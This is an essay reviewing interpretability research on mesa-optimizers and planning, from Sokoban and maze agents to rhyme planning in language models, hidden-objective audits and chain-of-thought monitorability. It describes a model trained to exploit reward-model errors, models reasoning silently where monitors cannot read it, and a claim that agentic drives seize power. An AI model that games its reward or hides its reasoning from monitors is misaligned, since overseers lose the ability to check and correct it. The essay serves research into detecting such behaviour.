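Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) say their work answers "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They had already called the agent a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, where the main evidence was that it benefited from extra time. A reader objected that this didn't establish search, which the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. The later work on the weights largely answers this objection by identifying how routes grow and how one route suppresses another. Any remaining doubt is mostly about the objective.

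In A\*, the rule that evaluates paths is separate from the procedure that extends them, so a programmer can change either one alone. The Sokoban agent combines the two, and the same activation records both that a box should go right and how strong the case for that route is. The preference for targets is also spread over several sets of weights. Some start route fragments beside a target, and others stop a route when it reaches one. Eight of the 96 channels mostly mark where the targets are, but they don't encode that boxes should end up there.

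A good test would replace the objective and leave the planning machinery as it is, whereas editing the arrows replaces part of the plan. Researchers could, for example, write the signal for a target onto an empty square. If routes then extended towards that square and retreated from dead ends on the way, the destination would at least be a replaceable input. Making the agent gather boxes in corners, or keep them off targets, would be a stronger demonstration, because a moved target is still the same kind of goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban, presumably because the game has only one kind of goal.

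Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the agent's objective differs from its training reward because the strength of a route doesn't reflect the penalty for each step, though they consider the difference benign. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. Even a mild difference meets this definition if it leads to different choices somewhere.

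But an agent can also choose a long route because it searches badly. A chess program that overlooks a checkmate still has checkmate as its objective. To separate the two explanations, we can check which route the agent chooses after it has found both. In the experiment with routes of 13 and 7 squares, both routes reached the target and the agent still chose the longer one. When Bush and colleagues opened shortcuts during play, the plan changed in only three of their five examples. These results suggest that the arrows measure whether a box can reach a target, and that length stops mattering once a route connects them. The evidence is weak, since one experiment used an artificial starting state and the other had only five levels.

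Alternatively, the step penalty may have shaped how the search runs without becoming part of what it searches for, since short routes usually connect first.

Whether the Sokoban agent qualifies depends on what it means for an objective to be "explicitly represented". It does not qualify on a strict reading, which requires the objective to be a distinct part of the network that the search uses and that could score any plan. On a looser reading, the agent qualifies at least when it chooses a route for a single box. That reading requires only that some internal quantity reflect where each option leads and determine which option the network keeps.

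The looser reading is more reasonable for deciding whether mesa-optimizers exist. Gradient descent doesn't particularly favor networks that keep an objective and a search in separate parts. Hubinger and colleagues also use human brains as their analogy for mesa-optimizers, and nobody has found a self-contained objective in a brain. But the strict reading matters to anyone who hopes to read or replace a network's goal, and the Sokoban agent is a disappointing example for that purpose.

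### Regression inside a transformer

Taufeeque and colleagues say "agentic" because other researchers had already used "mesa-optimizer" for transformers that take no actions. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers s, and the next is Ws plus noise. W is a random table of numbers that differs for every sequence, so the network can't memorise it and has to estimate it from the items so far.

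A standard way to do this is to choose a linear model Φ that minimises the squared error on those items:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖².

von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer, without the usual softmax, can perform a step of gradient descent on L. Suppose that the items are single numbers, the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and Φ starts at 0. The network has two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. A step of size 0.1 raises Φ by

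0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1,

so the prediction for the next number is 1 × 4 = 4. A second step raises Φ by another 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5, which gives a prediction of 6. The right answer is 8. Attention suits this calculation because it can weight each earlier outcome by how well its input matches the present one. For the first step, this gives 0.1 × (2×(1×4) + 4×(2×4)) = 4, the same prediction.

After training, single-layer networks performed this gradient step almost exactly. In standard transformers with three or seven layers, prediction error fell as sequences grew longer, much as it would with three or seven steps of a more elaborate version of gradient descent. This evidence is less direct because it comes from matching errors and from probes. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform the gradient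 step if the first items of the sequences meet a certain condition. The trained network recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition.

In some ways this is a clearer case than the Sokoban agent, because the objective is a known formula. The options are the possible values of Φ, and each step moves to a value with less error. But calling this "search" stretches the word, because a single step doesn't compare candidates and the network doesn't have to calculate the error itself.

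However, the options are settings of a temporary model inside the network, and the objective measures how well that model fits numbers the network has already received. It doesn't favour any particular next number, or any action that would make later numbers easier to predict. A network could minimise this error perfectly and still have no goal about the world. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting.

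### Retargeting the search

If a network did keep its goal separate from its search, engineers might be able to replace the goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would find the AI's internal concept of something they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would also find its general-purpose search process and rewire it to use this concept as its objective. The mesa-objective would then match the intended objective, because engineers would set it directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

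The proposal assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and that its search can work with many different goals. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic argued that the second assumption is probably false, because a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work would be producing good candidates, and the process that produces them may suit only the old goal. Another commenter said that Stockfish's search could in principle maximise the number of pawns instead of winning, but its rules for judging positions would not help with the new goal.

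Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own rules of thumb by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. He expects a capable system to call the same search repeatedly on new subproblems, which would require the search to accept different goals. The critic conceded that a trained network might have this structure, but still expected search to play a smaller part than specialised knowledge.

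*Institutional AI* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that training is likely to produce mesa-optimization in capable systems, because a search procedure can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, adapts to varied environments better than stored responses, and helps with tasks that require planning. The game networks support this only in part. The Othello network learned a patchwork of local rules from millions of different games, although its task of predicting legal moves doesn't require planning. Sokoban does require planning, and the agent trained on it learned a fairly compact procedure. But that agent applies the same weights at every square and every tick, which makes a repeated procedure easier to learn. Leela's layers each have their own weights, and the evidence for search in Leela is weaker.

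None of the networks has everything that retargeting needs. The tree-solving transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied copies the goal into a known position and climbs the tree from whatever node is there, so its goal can be replaced, but it has hardly any alternatives to compare. The Sokoban agent does compare alternatives, but it has no separate goal to replace. Giving the maze agent a false cheese location can redirect the mouse, but this often fails when the location is far from the route to the top-right corner. The critics would predict roughly this if the rest of the network has specialised in the places where it found cheese in training.

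The Craftax experiment was a direct attempt at retargeting. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found that retraining on the same reward with five different environment seeds changed many of the same weights, which suggests that these weights are connected to the task. Transplanting the weights for two rewards at once generally made the agent pursue both. But each set of weights was specific to one task, so this isn't retargeting in Wentworth's sense.

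In *The Plan* (2025), his update of 31 December 2025, Wentworth's final step is still to find a good target among an AI's concepts and retarget the search. His research is mainly about the other assumption, that different minds arrive at the same concepts. A commenter doubts this for concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work. Experiments on board games and mazes can't settle that dispute, because the goals in them are squares and pieces.

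### Several drives instead of one objective

Shard theory is another account of what training produces. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Berkeley AI research centre CHAI, summarises the original version by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the maze agent. They describe human values as influences on decisions, or "shards", that become active in particular contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it grow stronger and spread to similar situations. *Shard Theory*, a reference page last edited in January 2026, applies the same idea to neural networks. Reward strengthens the circuits that were active, so they are more likely to steer behaviour on similar inputs.

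The maze agent seems to fit this account, and Mini and colleagues conclude that it has "multiple, context-dependent goals". But an agent with a single objective could also choose cheese in one maze and the corner in another. Suppose its objective gives 10 for cheese and 6 for the corner, and subtracts 1 for each step. If the corner is two steps away, the agent will prefer cheese that is three steps away (7 against 4) but not cheese that is nine steps away (1 against 4).

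The influence of straight-line distance would be harder to explain this way, but it was also the least certain of the three distance effects. The edits are better evidence for several drives, because some cheese channels matter only in certain parts of the maze, and researchers could separately weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen that of the corner. The Craftax post also favours a similar interpretation, in which retraining strengthens particular shards rather than redirecting a long-term plan.

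Shard theory and mesa-optimization are compatible. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses of the theory, and one is that active shards bid for plans, so several drives could share one planner. The Sokoban agent looks less like this, because its competing arrows are different ways to reach the same kind of goal. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* suggested, though, that a "confusion" shard might be involved, and doubted that the agent would behave as a utility maximizer. With so few networks to compare, the simplest explanation is that a puzzle with one goal left little room for separate drives, whereas the maze and Craftax rewarded habits that could diverge.

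An agent with several drives is not necessarily safer. Another of the nine theses is that agentic shards will seize power.

### Wrong goals without search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that mesa-optimizers may internalise goals that differ from the training objective, which leads to goal misgeneralization. A network can also misgeneralize without any search. Suppose the agent rewarded for reaching red doors trains in open rooms and learns only to turn towards the nearest red thing and walk, which always works there. It does this without comparing plans or predicting consequences. When the doors are blue, it will walk just as competently to a red object that isn't a door.

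*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that a mesa-optimizer's objective may not match the training cost, because the two only have to agree on the training data. The same is true of this agent's rule, so finding no search in a network would not show that the network is safe.

Search affects what a network can do with a wrong goal. The agent in the example would get stuck behind the first wall, while one that searched could find a way around it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an optimizer might take extreme actions its designers never intended, and they worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. But a network with a large enough collection of learned responses could also be competent in many situations.

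Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but acknowledged in a footnote that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient. The game networks give some reason to doubt that search is either. The maze agent heads for the top-right corner in many mazes, although nobody has found a search inside it. The Sokoban agent does search, yet it sometimes pushes two boxes on and off the same target indefinitely.

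## What the findings say about frontier language models

The game results show that ordinary training can produce a board, a street map or a limited search inside a network that nobody designed to contain one. They don't show whether the same mechanisms arise in frontier language models, the most capable that companies have built, or whether probes, patching and edits would detect them there. Both questions need evidence from language models, and answering one would not settle the other. A model might plan in a form that current tools miss, or the tools might work well on a model that does not plan.

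### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a commercial language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token between the two lines. The researchers had expected the model, which predicts one word at a time, to write most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

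To find these features, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million features that are mostly inactive on any one input, and traced which of them led to "rabbit". The substitute is an imperfect copy, so they checked the result by editing the model's own activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they also added a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. This edit worked only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, 70% of the time the line ended with the word they had inserted.

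This meets the standard that Taufeeque and colleagues set for a plan in Sokoban. The plan also affects the words before the rhyme, because the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable. The case for calling it search is weaker. Two candidate rhymes are active at once, as two routes can be in the Sokoban agent, but the sound of the first line is enough to activate both, and nobody has found connections that compare the lines they would lead to.

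Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute model has no features for some of the words. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moves information from one word to another.

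### Rhymes in open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same mechanism in three families of open models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline, and did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the newline with those from a first line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, although the probes had worked there too. Those models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout and do not use the copy at the newline.

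Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. Patching what these heads carry from the rhyme word to the newline changed 57% of completions, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the newline. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time, which identified L12H12 in Leela's network, would have found nothing here. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect varied widely between them.

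Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning more strictly. A model plans only if its internal target also shapes the words before it, which they call backward planning. A model that has received "The capital of Texas" may activate "Austin" immediately, but that alone doesn't meet the definition, because the next word is "is" whatever the answer. A simple test is to have the model complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model hasn't written yet.

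In the Qwen-3 family, the two smallest models always chose "a" over "an". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Setting its features for planned words such as "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, which often chose the wrong article. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the planned word affects the choice of article partly through other features.

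The result for couplets was less positive. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the 14-billion-parameter model towards a different rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the model did not seem to write the middle of the line to fit the new ending. With the steering still on, it was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the line it had written under steering.

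Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more confident. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and could redirect the rhyme in all of them by steering at the last word of the first line. This is weak evidence of planning, because the edit may only change what the model takes the first line to rhyme with. A model that chose its rhyme only at the final word would also change it. Their better test removes the first line and the final word of the second, and has the model finish what remains. If a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" in order to reach "trick", it should often supply "trick" again, or a word that rhymes with it. Every model returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme at a similar rate, although the first line had not changed.

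These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering during their main comparison, and steering may make a model produce the new rhyme after almost any line. Without steering, the original rhyme returned only about 60% of the time after the altered lines, compared with nearly 100% after the original ones, though the second figure is inflated because they selected successful couplets. On balance, there is good evidence that many language models prepare for a particular word a short way ahead. The evidence that a plan organises a whole line comes mostly from Haiku.

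The way models plan also seems to differ from task to task. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, but heads of this kind contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that models learn to plan separately for each common task. Such planning is less general than the general-purpose search that Wentworth hopes to retarget.

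Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". A Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner, by contrast, has to continue from that position. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own output would likewise make the model continue from its own mistakes, and companies now use a great deal of it. Planning could therefore be more developed in current frontier models than in the models studied, but none of the rhyme experiments tests this.

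### Mazes as text

Behavioural tests on mazes give less support to the idea that language models have a general world model. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li and colleagues tested four of the lighter commercial models from 2025 on mazes ranging from 5×5 to 9×9 squares. Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 80% to 86% of the mazes up to 7×7 when it was given a list of connected squares and told to reason step by step. It solved 16% to 34% when the same mazes were drawn with characters for walls and open squares. Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes given as lists when it was told to reason step by step, and almost none without that instruction.

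The researchers also asked the models four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. The models mostly worked out the answer to the repeated question from scratch. Li and colleagues conclude that these models do not build robust spatial world models.

The difference between formats is strong evidence that the models don't build an equally good map from every description, but they may still build one from some descriptions. A model may fail to work out which characters in a drawing are neighbours and still build a usable map from a list, as the small maze transformers do. A model with a map could also work out a repeated answer again instead of reusing it. The scoring was strict too, because a path counted only if it exactly matched the reference solution, even though the mazes had loops that could allow other valid paths. Li and colleagues did not examine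 activations, so they have no equivalent of the edits that opened walls in Terry's maze. Their results are also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### From the cheese vector to language models

Of all the methods in the maze work, steering has travelled furthest. Four of the maze researchers, including Alex Turner and Ulisse Mini, were among the authors of *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They subtracted a language model's activations on one short prompt from those on a contrasting one, such as "Hate" from "Love", and added the difference while the model wrote. Maar and colleagues took their intervention from that work, and the averaging from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. Their steering vector is

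s = 1.5 × (mean activations for the new rhyme − mean activations for the old rhyme),

with 85 first lines for each rhyme. The average removes much of what is peculiar to any one line. The cheese vector, by contrast, came from a single maze.

Steering with such simple arithmetic can be more effective than complex methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites one case, Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested.

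There is good evidence that this tool carries over to large models, but it is less clear what it reveals about their goals. The dispute over whether channel 55 represented a desire for cheese or a belief about its location is harder to settle in a language model, because a direction that makes the model more agreeable might represent an aim, a tone of voice or a guess about the user. In a maze, researchers could at least test the two interpretations by moving the cheese.

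### What text lacks

A frontier model usually receives its goal in the prompt. A probe that detects "book a flight to Oslo" in the activations may be detecting only a record of the request, like the destination in the taxi network. An objective of the model's own would have to persist when the request changes.

Human text makes even this test difficult, because it is full of people with goals. A model can predict a story better if it represents what a character wants, and an argument better if it represents the conclusion the writer is working toward. Karvonen's chess network showed a simple version of this problem when it lowered its play to match weak players. Researchers who find a plan in a language model therefore also have to determine whether the plan is the model's own or that of a character or writer it is predicting.

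In networks trained on chess and Sokoban, the activations line up with the squares of the board, so researchers could guess where to look for a future move. Text has no such grid, and even in a regular form like the couplet, the activations that affect the rhyme are at the newline in one model and at the last word of the first line in another. A plan for a long piece of software could be spread over thousands of tokens.

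Language tasks also usually have no known best action. A pronouncing dictionary can check whether words rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen used another language model to judge whether steered stories were coherent, and they read a sample themselves to judge whether the text led up to the planned ending. They point out that a hidden goal may not produce a single revealing word that researchers could trace back from. They suggest tracing a broader behaviour instead, such as a refusal, once someone has found a direction in the activations that corresponds to it.

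### Finding an objective that someone planted

One way to get a known answer to check against is to train an objective into a language model and see whether other people can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors. It also exploited others that this second stage had never rewarded, as if it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

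Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training method then investigated the model. Three identified the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not identify it.

This is the best evidence that internal tools can help find an objective in a large language model, but the teams did not rely on those tools alone. A planted objective is also probably easier to find than one that arises in training. The documents described this one in words, so the model had learned concepts for it and the training data contained the evidence. Nobody described the top-right corner to the maze agent, and a goal learned that way may have no short description and may compete with other goals. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find.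 If an audit of an ordinary model found nothing, the model might have no hidden objective, or the auditors might have missed it.

### Reasoning that is not written down

Unlike the game networks, language models can search by writing out a chain of thought before answering. In it, they try an approach, find a fault and try another. Developers can read this text, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that they invest in doing so alongside other safety methods, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. As the swapped A\* logs described earlier show, a model may not use what it writes in the way a reader would expect.

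In March 2026, OpenAI still had encouraging evidence that models would find it hard to hide something from a monitor, because they were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning on request. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training after pretraining reduced it.

By November, the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write when they reason. Unwritten reasoning improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both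 measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

Perplexity is close to what pretraining minimises, so developers can't easily avoid this side effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their figures. draganover also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The Sokoban agent also repeats its layers and can carry out a limited search without writing anything down, but this doesn't show that a looped language model does so.

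A model can reason silently without pursuing a hidden goal. For example, it could do a long sum in its activations with no objective beyond answering the question. The shift toward silent reasoning matters because it moves more of the computation out of the text, where anyone can read it, and into activations, where researchers need tools like those in the game studies to interpret it.

These tools cannot yet give a full account of a frontier model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for such an account by breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its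 reasoning. Methods that translate activations into words have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

One newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect later computation, averages the estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to read out concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably found the intermediate facts that a model used in its reasoning. The lens is a quick way to see what a model may be computing but, like a probe, can't show by itself whether a concept affects the answer.

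### Whether to study small networks first

The strongest reason to begin with small networks is that they expose bad methods. For example, researchers could read a Sokoban agent's path with a probe but could rarely use the probe to change it. Ma and Rui found the same gap between reading and changing in models tens of thousands of times larger. Small networks also take little compute to retrain from different starting points, and they are simple enough for someone to label every channel by hand.

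Some mechanisms look alike in models of very different sizes. Hanna and Ameisen note that Gemma-2, with two billion parameters, answers two-step questions with a circuit resembling the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. If such similarities are common, researchers can learn what to look for in a large model by carefully studying a small one.

The opposing argument is that small networks have clean internal parts because their tasks are simple and regular. The Sokoban agent has channels for "box right" partly because its input is a grid, its boxes move in four directions and every level has the same kind of goal. A researcher who expects to find equally clean parts in a language model may see them where they don't exist, or stop after explaining the few parts that are clean. Nanda, who worked on both Othello-GPT and the rhyme experiments, has moved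 away from this kind of research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where they can measure progress directly.

The small version may also lack the mechanism altogether. Among the Gemma-3 models, patching the newline redirected the rhyme only in the one with 27 billion parameters, and never in those with 4 or 12 billion. A full explanation of how the 12-billion-parameter model handles a couplet would have given no reason to expect a plan at the newline in the next size up.

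This is a good argument against using small networks to predict what a frontier model contains, but a weak one against using them to test tools. Ma and Rui could identify the change in Gemma because they used patching as well as probes, and work on much smaller networks had already shown that both were needed. Outsiders cannot yet make even this check on the strongest models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether techniques developed on open models work on the companies' private architectures, but expects at least some of them to transfer.
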